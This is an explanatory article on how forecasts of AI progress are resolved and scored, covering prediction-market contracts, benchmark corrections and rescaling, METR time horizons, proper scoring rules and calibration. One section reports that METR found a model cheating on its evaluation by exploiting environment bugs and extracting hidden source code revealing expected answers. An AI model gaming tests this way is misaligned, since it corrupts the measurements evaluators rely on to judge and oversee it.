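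One plausible explanation is that some forecasters may have become more doubtful about AI, though it is hard to see which of the four criteria would have made them so. Judging by the report's arithmetic, I find a second explanation more likely. Each month that capable systems exist and the question stays open gives forecasters evidence that nobody intends to run the tests, or that the administrators will be strict.

 

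A longer wait can then coincide with faster progress. Forecasters are predicting when Metaculus will close the question, which is only loosely related to when the capability arrives.

Metaculus has a companion question on the first "general" AI system, with harder requirements. They include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, high scores on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The robot requirement affects the forecast date most. A forecaster could expect software to do nearly all office work by 2030 and still answer 2035 because they think robots won't be able to assemble the car until then.

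### Which model is "best"?

Contracts on which company has the best AI model settle within weeks, so they avoid most of these problems, but their outcomes depend on the settings of a web page. Many use the leaderboard long known as Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the one they prefer. The operators turn the votes into scores. If two models score A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so voters prefer a model with a ten-point lead about 51.4% of the time.

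Voters tend to like long answers with headings, lists and bold type. The operators therefore offer "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the statistical model to estimate how often each AI model would win if the answers looked alike. Polymarket has listed some contracts with style control on and others with it off. Contracts also differ on whether they pay for the highest score or the top rank. The leaderboard's traditional rank accounts for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose lower confidence limit is above its own upper limit, so models that the votes can't separate share a rank.

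Here is an invented example, in which every score has a margin of seven points either way.

| Setting | Model X | Model Y | Highest score | Top rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style control off | 1,500 | 1,490 | X | Tie |
| Style control on | 1,480 | 1,488 | Y | Tie |

The same votes lead to three different answers about which model is best. If models tie, the outcome of a contract on rank depends on its tie-break rule. In 2025, Polymarket broke ties alphabetically by company name, which would have put Google ahead of xAI.

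Companies can influence the leaderboard too. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which was different from the model it released to the public. A trader who had tested only the public model would have misjudged Llama 4's rank on the leaderboard.

It also matters whether a contract names a company or a specific model. Around June 2026, Struct listed one contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month and another on whether the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.6 would be the best model on June 13. Both stood at 89%, with $1.85 million traded on the first and about $65,000 on the second. If Anthropic had released a stronger model on June 12, holders of the first contract would have benefited, but holders of the second could have lost their entire stake.

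## What happens when the measure changes before the forecast comes due?

A contract on next month's leaderboard usually settles on the same test that traders saw when they bought it. A year-long forecast often doesn't, because the people who maintain the measure may delete it, correct it, recalculate its scale, run out of hard tasks for it, or publish two versions of the result. Someone then has to decide which number the forecaster was predicting.

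Several of these problems affected the AI Digest 2025 survey, run by a website and newsletter about AI. In it, 421 people forecast test scores, risk ratings, company revenue and public opinion for the end of 2025. Their benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate overall, but some of the outcomes are less certain than they appear in the published figures.

### A deleted risk category

The survey included a question about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks severe risks from its models. In the 2023 version, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI had rated persuasion medium, and the median respondent gave a 40% chance that it would rise to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so the question ended as "N/A", according to Epoch AI.

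The organisers could have resolved the question as no, since the rating never rose, and the median forecast would then have earned a Brier score of 0.16. But that resolution would have rewarded sceptical forecasters for an edit to a document, which is no evidence of how persuasive the models were. The organisers could also have asked a panel to apply the 2023 definition of "high" to the models of late 2025, but the panel would have needed test results that OpenAI no longer had the same reason to produce. By then, annulling the question was the fairest choice available. Because OpenAI rated its own models and could stop doing so, a better question would have said in advance who would apply the old definition if the company dropped the category.

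### Tests with errors in them

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and automated tests check each solution. The survey's median forecast for the best score was 88%, and the actual best score was 80.9%. In its review, Epoch AI called the gap slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty problems explained the gap, because separate analyses had suggested an error rate of only 5% to 10%.

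In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after an audit. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed the faulty tests would score about 84%, so the median forecast may have been higher than a perfect programmer could score.

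Faulty tests don't set a strict limit on scores, though. Epoch AI had found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems, Epoch's count across all models combined, which leaves about 65 unsolved. If OpenAI's count of 82 is right, models must have passed at least 17 of the faulty tests. A faulty test may reject some correct solutions and accept others. Models may also have remembered the expected solution, since the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because memorised answers raise scores while faulty tests lower them, simple arithmetic can't correct the 80.9%. The resolution should stand, because respondents were predicting the published score. But a tracker should note the audit beside it, so that readers don't take the shortfall as proof that coding ability grew more slowly than expected.

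The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, reissued it. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The 40.7% was scored on the uncorrected test, so nobody knows how close the forecast would have been on a corrected one.

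The hardest part of the benchmark, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports a best score of about 5% on the original set in July 2025 and 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set. Suppose someone predicted in 2025 that an AI would solve 90% of Tier 4 by the end of 2026. Using the original set to resolve the forecast would mean marking correct answers wrong wherever the answer key was wrong. The corrected set is therefore closer to what the forecaster meant, even though it didn't exist when she made the forecast.

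### How METR's scale moved

In both of those cases somebody found mistakes in a test, but a scale can also change because its owner improves it. METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53 (METR, 2026). Models that had not changed since their release received new time horizons.

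| Model | 50% horizon, first edition | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Someone might have forecast that a model released by the end of August 2025 would reach three hours. GPT-5 came out that month. A tracker would have marked the forecast as missed if it resolved it in September 2025, but as met if it waited until February 2026.

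METR's change of tasks also affected forecasts of the rate of progress. Estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of his analysis, but he varied the treatment of human completion times, not the tasks. A forecast about the trend is safer than one about a level, but it still depends on which tasks METR includes.

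In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon calculation. Its formula gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so a steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together. The software had penalized steepness, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. METR reported that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that the 80% horizons had generally been too low. The correction therefore made some forecasts of the 50% horizon look too optimistic and some forecasts of the 80% horizon look too cautious.

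Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon has changed much more than its 50% horizon. On the first edition, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon, as The Decoder reported, was 27 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours and 49 minutes. The 50% figure rose in January and fell in March, ending almost where it began, while the 80% figure rose by four fifths.

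The choice of curve also affects the result. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The standard curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it and lengthen the 50% horizon. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A forecast of a long 50% horizon could therefore turn out wrong because a model became more reliable on short tasks.

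### What happens when the hard tasks run out?

METR has little data at the top of its scale. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people completing only five of them and estimated the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so solving or failing one or two of these can change a model's position on the chart considerably.

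In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours;
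- about 71 hours if the cheating attempts are left out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, so a resolver could cite that rule and record 11.3 hours. But METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

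These figures can still settle some questions. If the threshold was four hours, the answer is yes, because even the strictest calculation has a lower bound of five hours. If the threshold was 24 hours, the answer depends on how one treats the cheating, and the resolver should use a fallback source or annul the question.

### Two scores on the same day

On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of interactive environments that people can solve without special training. The foundation used a different harness for each score. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which has features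 OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

Official results support both a yes and a no to the question of whether any AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure, so it is the better default for comparing companies or measuring progress over time. On that score, the rise from Claude Opus 5's 30.16% in July is about 32 points. Measuring from the July score to Astra's 99.9% would more than double the apparent gain, because it would include the effect of a change of software. But the higher score is relevant evidence if the forecaster wanted to know whether a complete system could master the test. The question needed to specify a harness, or at least whether a developer could supply its own tools.

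A less obvious version of this problem affected the FrontierMath question in the AI Digest survey. Respondents saw a starting score of about 24% for OpenAI's o3 model, from OpenAI's own tests. The outcome of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Progress over the year was therefore about 17 points using both sources, or 22 points using only Epoch AI's results.

### Late and missing results

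Even a measure that stays the same is of little use if nobody tests the right models on it in time. The survey included a question on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a standard set by human experts. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, but that outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if someone had tested them.

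The two missing problems could have changed the result considerably. Gemini's score over all seven would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on those two, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. The problems also have different maximum scores, from 1.25 to 2.53. The highest possible average is 1.82 over all seven, but for a set of five it ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. The forecast may well have been good, but its error of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the outcome.

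The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%. The organisers first recorded an outcome of 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its review. The change doubled the forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13. The test's maintainers also replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and later revised a further 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks use live data from the web. Scores from different months may therefore not be comparable, even if they were recorded correctly.

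The starting values given to respondents can also be out of date. The organisers put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure was from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone came to about $6.4 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, which is more than six times the $4.7 billion figure but less than five times the $6.4 billion one. The organisers also updated the starting score for SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened, so early and late respondents had different information.

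METR's chart went more than six months without an update in 2026. In October, Metavert still found nothing newer than the May 8 update, and Kinniment and colleagues published the next round on November 20. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have roughly tripled between those updates. A tracker that treated the chart as current in early November would have made AI look much weaker than it was.

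A resolver also has to check more than one source. The three figures for Sol appeared in a separate report in June, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another such report, on Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22. METR warns readers not to treat its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. The highest number on its chart is the highest only among the models it chose to test and has finished testing.

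### Freezing, substituting, converting and annulling

One fix is to freeze the measure by judging the forecast on the edition of the test that existed when the forecaster made it. Nobody can then change the test in a way that helps one side. But a frozen test keeps its mistakes, and its tasks may leak into training data. If it has too few hard tasks, it also makes strong models look more alike than they are. Sometimes the frozen edition has no results for the period the forecast covers. METR calculated horizons on its first edition only for models up to November 2025, so a forecast frozen to that edition and due in 2026 has no METR result to resolve it.

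Naming a fallback source avoids that problem, provided that the source is independent. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* would be a poor fallback for METR's own figures because Epoch AI takes its data directly from METR. An independent source will usually give higher or lower figures. METR found similar growth in other kinds of work but quite different horizons, so switching sources could alone decide a close question. OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 was more than five points above Epoch AI's, which suggests that a developer's own figure may be too high. Question writers should compare the two sources on existing models and set a separate threshold for each.

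A grader can still score the original forecast by converting it to the new scale, but must choose a conversion ratio. Suppose someone forecast a horizon of 10 hours on METR's first edition. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% in Time Horizon 1.1, so applying its ratio converts the forecast to 15.5 hours. Applying Claude Opus 4.5's ratio gives about 11 hours. The second conversion is more defensible because that model's horizon is closer to the forecast 10 hours, but a grader who already knows the result could justify either. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) made this kind of adjustment before comparing METR's 80% horizons with the scenario.

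A single exchange rate also assumes that the two scales differ by the same proportion at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) casts doubt on that assumption. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily. It therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length, so a conversion factor estimated from short tasks may be badly wrong for long ones.

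Annulment avoids giving anyone a wrong score, but it can distort a track record because measures don't fail at random. Developers tend to abandon a test once models score close to the maximum, so fast progress causes more annulments than slow progress. If six of ten forecasts of rapid progress were right, but three of those six are annulled because the tests became too easy, the record shows three hits out of seven, or 43% instead of 60%. If companies instead drop measures on which they are doing badly, forecasts of rapid progress can look more accurate than they were. Trackers should publish their annulled questions with the reason for each, so that readers can see which kinds of forecast are being removed.

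The best choice depends on what the forecaster meant to predict. If the target was a published score due within months, freezing the measure is usually right. If it was a capability, the resolver should accept corrections until the deadline and then stop, so that the outcome can be final. Conversion works best as a check, because a forecast that succeeds on both scales or fails on both can be resolved without choosing an exact rate. Annulment is for cases where reasonable methods put the outcome on different sides of the threshold and the question gives no way to choose between them.

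### The best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast what the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published its November round about six weeks before that date, but whoever resolves the question still has several decisions to make.

On Time Horizon 1.1, Naam's figure of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon already exceeds the forecast median of 3.4 hours. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable. The 80% horizon deserves more trust because it falls in a range with many more tasks, but it comes from the same fitted curve. METR found that other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Using only METR's private tasks lowered most of those horizons, and a cut of just over 15% would put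 Mythos Preview below the median.

The November edition has longer tasks, which should make it better at measuring strong models. Newsroom America reports that it also includes more open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Anyone using this edition to resolve a forecast has to check which tasks METR counted towards the horizon, because including tasks that require judgement could lower the horizon.

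Press reports of the new results need careful reading. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which would give 4 hours here. In METR's experiment with perfect scores on short tasks, it was about a quarter, which would give 10 hours.

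The forecast also needs a definition of "best." Metavert lists 80% horizons of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 (interval 27 to 170) and 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 (interval 32 to 132). These intervals overlap too much to show which model is better. Taking the highest of many such estimates tends to overstate the true maximum, because the top-scoring model often had good luck on a few tasks. The resolver must also decide whether unreleased models count, and whether METR must publish the figure by December 31 or can test a model later if it existed by then.

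Based on these figures, the experts' median was probably too low. But they were predicting a quantity, so their score depends on how far off they were. If the outcome is 4 hours, their error would be less than a tenth of what it would be if the outcome is 10 hours.

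## How is a forecast scored, both after the outcome and before it?

Once a resolver has settled a question's outcome, scoring a forecast takes only arithmetic. If p is the probability the forecaster gave the event and y is the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score is (p − y)² and the log score is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Unlike the Brier score, the log score is better when it is higher. With base-2 logarithms, the log score is measured in bits, and halving the probability given to the actual outcome lowers it by one bit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the extremes as 0 for a forecaster who put 100% on the correct outcome and minus infinity for one who put 0% on it.

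### Why both scores reward honest probabilities

*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists a simpler penalty than the Brier score, the absolute difference between p and y. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance, this penalty rewards her for exaggerating, because her expected penalty is 0.48 if she reports 60% and only 0.40 if she reports 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises her expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.40.

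The same holds for any belief. If she believes b and reports p, her expected Brier score is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which her report cannot change. The second term is zero only when p equals b. Her expected log score is b log p + (1 − b) log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals b. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

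The Brier and log scores differ most on very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, while their log scores are −6.6 and −13.3 bits. The log score therefore suits questions about rare disasters, where one in a hundred and one in ten thousand call for different precautions. However, if a forecaster gives an event 0% and it happens, the log score is minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

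Both scores reward forecasters for predicting what the resolver will record, which may differ from what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by a program with web search. If 3% of resolutions are wrong, a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of an event should report about 97%.

### How much can one gold medal settle?

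The table scores the two forecasts from the olympiad bet, Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's "above 16%", taken here as 16%.

| | Forecast of 16% | Forecast of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if yes | 0.706 | 0.846 |
| Log score if yes | −2.64 bits | −3.64 bits |
| Brier score if no | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Log score if no | −0.25 bits | −0.12 bits |

If the July 2025 results count as "yes", the higher forecast scores better by 0.141 on the Brier score and by exactly one bit on the log score, because 16% is twice 8%. Both forecasts did worse than an uninformed guess of 50%, which would have a Brier score of 0.25.

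One bit is also weak evidence about who understands AI better. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by odds of 2:1. An event with a true chance of 8% still happens about one time in twelve, and this could have been that time. Moving from even odds to 19:1 would take about 85 independent questions of this type, assuming 16% is the correct figure on every one. Most of them would resolve as no, which slightly favours the 8% forecaster, so the average gain is only about 0.05 bits per question.

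### Calibration needs many questions

Calibration is a property of a whole record and is hard to judge from a short one. Suppose a forecaster rates ten events 80% likely. If she is perfectly calibrated, there is still about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will happen. If she is badly overconfident and such events really happen 60% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that eight or more will happen and she will look well calibrated. Estimating her true rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 questions that she rated 80% likely. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 yes/no questions about AI and concludes that they are too few to show whether the site's forecasts are well calibrated.

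A forecaster can also be well calibrated and useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hundred cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did. But she knew much more about the election, and her Brier score reflects this, averaging 0.0085 per question, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.0099.

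The number of questions overstates the evidence when their outcomes are correlated, as they often are in AI. A single stronger model can settle a dozen benchmark questions in a week. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, forty questions carry about as much information as three independent ones.

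In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) compared forecasts with outcomes for 41 yes/no questions about AI developments. The median forecasts implied that about 17 would resolve as yes, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a count that low would have a probability of about 2.5%, but Dillon warned that they are probably correlated through overall progress in AI. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair would more than double the expected spread in the number of yes outcomes, so a shortfall of six would not be surprising.

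Correlation also helps gamblers win contests. Suppose twenty questions will all resolve as yes if AI progress is fast and all as no if it is slow, and fast and slow progress are equally likely. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 90% throughout has a worse expected score, 0.41, but half the time he scores 0.01. With enough entrants, a gambler will almost certainly come first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. A proper score encourages honesty only in people who care about their average score, and a prize for first place gives them a reason to maximise their chance of winning instead. Organisers can reduce the problem by judging forecasters over several separate periods.

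### Compared with what?

A Brier score of 0.15 is good on some questions and bad on others. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* gives two reference points, 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.33 for choosing probabilities at random. Neither is much use for rare events. If such events happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows only this rate and always says 5% will average 0.0475.

Mixing common and rare events in one average therefore hides some kinds of skill. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. A second forecaster knows nothing about the rare events but cuts her score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, so she averages about 0.10. She ranks first, although people worried about disasters would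 much rather consult the first forecaster. It helps to report scores separately for each type of question, as the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of score. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compared forecasts of quantities against a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the question's range as equally likely. A forecaster can beat this baseline by ruling out a few implausible values. For a measure with a history, such as METR's time horizon, a fairer baseline is a simple extrapolation of the existing trend.

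Forecasts also need to be from the same date to be compared. Someone who forecasts a December benchmark score in November has seen ten more months of models than someone who forecasts it in January. Prieto used the forecast that stood when each question closed. Dillon used the one that stood a quarter of the way through the time the question was open, partly because late forecasts often go to 1% or 99% once the answer is obvious. The two choices can give the same forecasters quite different records.

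### Scoring a forecast of a date

A forecast of when something will happen is best recorded as probabilities that it will have happened by various dates. Two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, have the same median date for a milestone, the end of 2028.

| Chance that the milestone arrives by the end of | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 2% |
| 2027 | 30% | 10% |
| 2028 | 50% | 50% |
| 2029 | 65% | 95% |
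| 2030 | 75% | 99% |

Each row is a yes/no forecast, so each can have a Brier score. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the first three rows resolve as no and the last two as yes. Ada averages 0.107 and Ben 0.053, so Ben's confidence gives him the better score. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, every row resolves as no, and the averages are 0.267 for Ada and 0.429 for Ben. As the dates get closer together, the sum of these squared errors becomes the continuous ranked probability score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, describes this score as an extension of scores for yes/no outcomes.

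The log score depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to the period in which the milestone arrived. If it arrives in 2029, Ada scores −2.7 bits for her 15% and Ben scores −1.2 bits for his 45%. If it arrives any time after 2030, Ada scores −2 bits for her 25% and Ben scores −6.6 bits for his 1%. Unlike the ranked score, the log score doesn't reward forecasters for putting probability on nearby years.

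Suppose 2028 ends without the milestone. Each forecaster takes a penalty of 0.25 on that row, the same as if the milestone had arrived by then, and the missed median doesn't refute either forecast. But what they should now predict does change. Ada gave 25% to 2029 and 2030 together, half of the 50% she had left, so her median moves to the end of 2030. If she now says "probably two more years", she is repeating her original forecast. Ben had put 90% of his remaining probability on 2029, so he would be changing his mind if he said the same.

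Many missed medians are stronger evidence against a forecaster than one. Under her own forecasts, the chance that ten independent milestones all fail to arrive by their median dates is about one in a thousand. A more sensitive test records where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. A quarter of the outcomes should fall below the 25th percentile, half below the median, and so on. Prieto ran this test on the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. The results showed no overall bias, but only because forecasters' underestimates of progress on benchmarks cancelled out their overestimates of growth in computing power and publications.

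### Successes can arrive early, but failures have to wait

A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as yes on any day before then, but it usually can't resolve as no until the deadline. Until then, too high a share of the resolved questions will have resolved as yes.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives each of ten independent milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and that 50% is correct for all of them. By the end of 2027, three have arrived. Her record now shows three resolved questions, all of them yes, so she appears far too cautious about AI. Her Brier score on the three is 0.25, while a rival who said 90% for all ten has a better score of 0.01. If two more milestones arrive by the deadline and the other five do not, her score will still be 0.25, but her rival's will rise to 0.41, reversing their early ranking.

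Counting the other seven as failures in 2027 would be wrong too, because they have three years left. It is more useful to compare the three arrivals with the number she expected by the end of 2027. If her 50% reflected a constant risk over the five years, each milestone had a 24% chance of arriving in the first two, so she expected 2.4 arrivals and got three. But if she expected nearly all the arrivals in 2029 and 2030, three by 2027 would be a sign that her forecasts were too slow. We can't tell which she expected from her single figure of 50% by 2030.

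Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, showed the effect by simulating 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the true chance of each. Whenever he took the data before the last deadline, her forecasts looked too low. He then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 of which had a scheduled date after he collected the data. Including those 35 raised the measured frequency of "yes" for the same forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. That is small, but Metaculus covers many subjects with fixed dates, such as elections and sports finals, while lists of AI milestones consist largely of events that could happen at any time.

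Dillon's data include 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. AI seemed to be moving much faster than expected when only the resolved questions were counted, but not when all 41 were. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. Across all 41, forecasters had given eleven at least a 25% chance of resolving by that time. Even at the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands, nearly six of those eleven should have resolved, but only four had. With so few questions, this doesn't show that AI was slower than expected.

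The bias goes the other way for questions about whether something will last. "Will this benchmark record stand until 2030?" can resolve early only as no. Early resolution can also reveal the answer to an AI system under test. If a system is asked in 2026 "Will this happen before 2036?" and can assume that the question has already resolved, it can infer that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one such test had resolved early in this way.

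The remedy is to fix the scoring dates in advance:

1. The forecaster gives a probability for each checkpoint, such as the end of every year, as Ada and Ben did.
2. At each checkpoint the tracker scores every question on the list, including those where nothing has happened, which count as "not yet".
3. The tracker reports results by checkpoint, and doesn't treat five checkpoints on one milestone as five independent forecasts.

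For old forecasts that give only a final deadline, Lehmann recommends leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the question has already resolved. This discards known outcomes, including some of the most striking ones. Keeping them requires assuming how the forecaster would have spread the probability over the years, and a constant risk is a doubtful assumption for a technology whose users expect it to keep improving.

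### When the outcome is decades away

Forecasts about the second half of the century can't get a Brier score in time to inform decisions. There is little evidence that people who forecast well over six months also forecast well over thirty years. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found few public records of scored forecasts that looked more than about a year ahead.

One approach is to score a forecast of a nearer event as a proxy for the distant one. Someone who expects AI to do most scientific research by 2045 could forecast how often AI systems will finish week-long research tasks in 2028. The proxy helps only if its outcome would noticeably change her 2045 forecast. If she gives the 2045 event a 60% chance after a good result in 2028 and 20% after a bad one, the proxy is informative. If the figures are 41% and 39%, even an excellent forecast for 2028 is almost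 no evidence about her judgement of 2045. Two people can also agree on everything up to 2028 and disagree completely about what comes after. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk (2022)* describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive.

Forecasters can state this link explicitly by answering conditional questions. A forecaster might give the 2028 result a 30% chance, and the 2045 event a 70% chance if that result occurs and 20% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast for 2045 must then be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 35%. If the 2028 result occurs and she still says 35%, either she has learned something else in the meantime or she never meant the 70%. Others can therefore check her forecasts for consistency years before the 2045 outcome is known.

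Conditional questions are much less reliable as a guide to policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may be sure that masks save lives and still predict more deaths if a mandate passes, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. The same problem could affect the question "If governments halt large training runs in 2028, will there be an AI disaster by 2030?" A halt is most likely after a frightening accident, so a high probability wouldn't show that halts are harmful. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if a policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged. That is the question policymakers care about, but nobody will ever observe the answer for a policy that governments didn't adopt.

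### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring lets forecasts be scored before the outcome is known. An organiser recruits people with good track records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. *Astral Codex Ten's Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

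Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other may not settle on their most careful estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious modelling 500 million. If a prize depends on all three agreeing, they can win it with any of these answers, and zero takes the least work. They will settle on the modelled answer if at least one of them is known to work hard whatever the others do, and if everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number. Choosing participants for their track records is meant to make both assumptions plausible.

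In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about COVID-19, the weather, share prices and oil, all with answers that would be known by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of expert forecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the accuracy group did somewhat better than the matching group.

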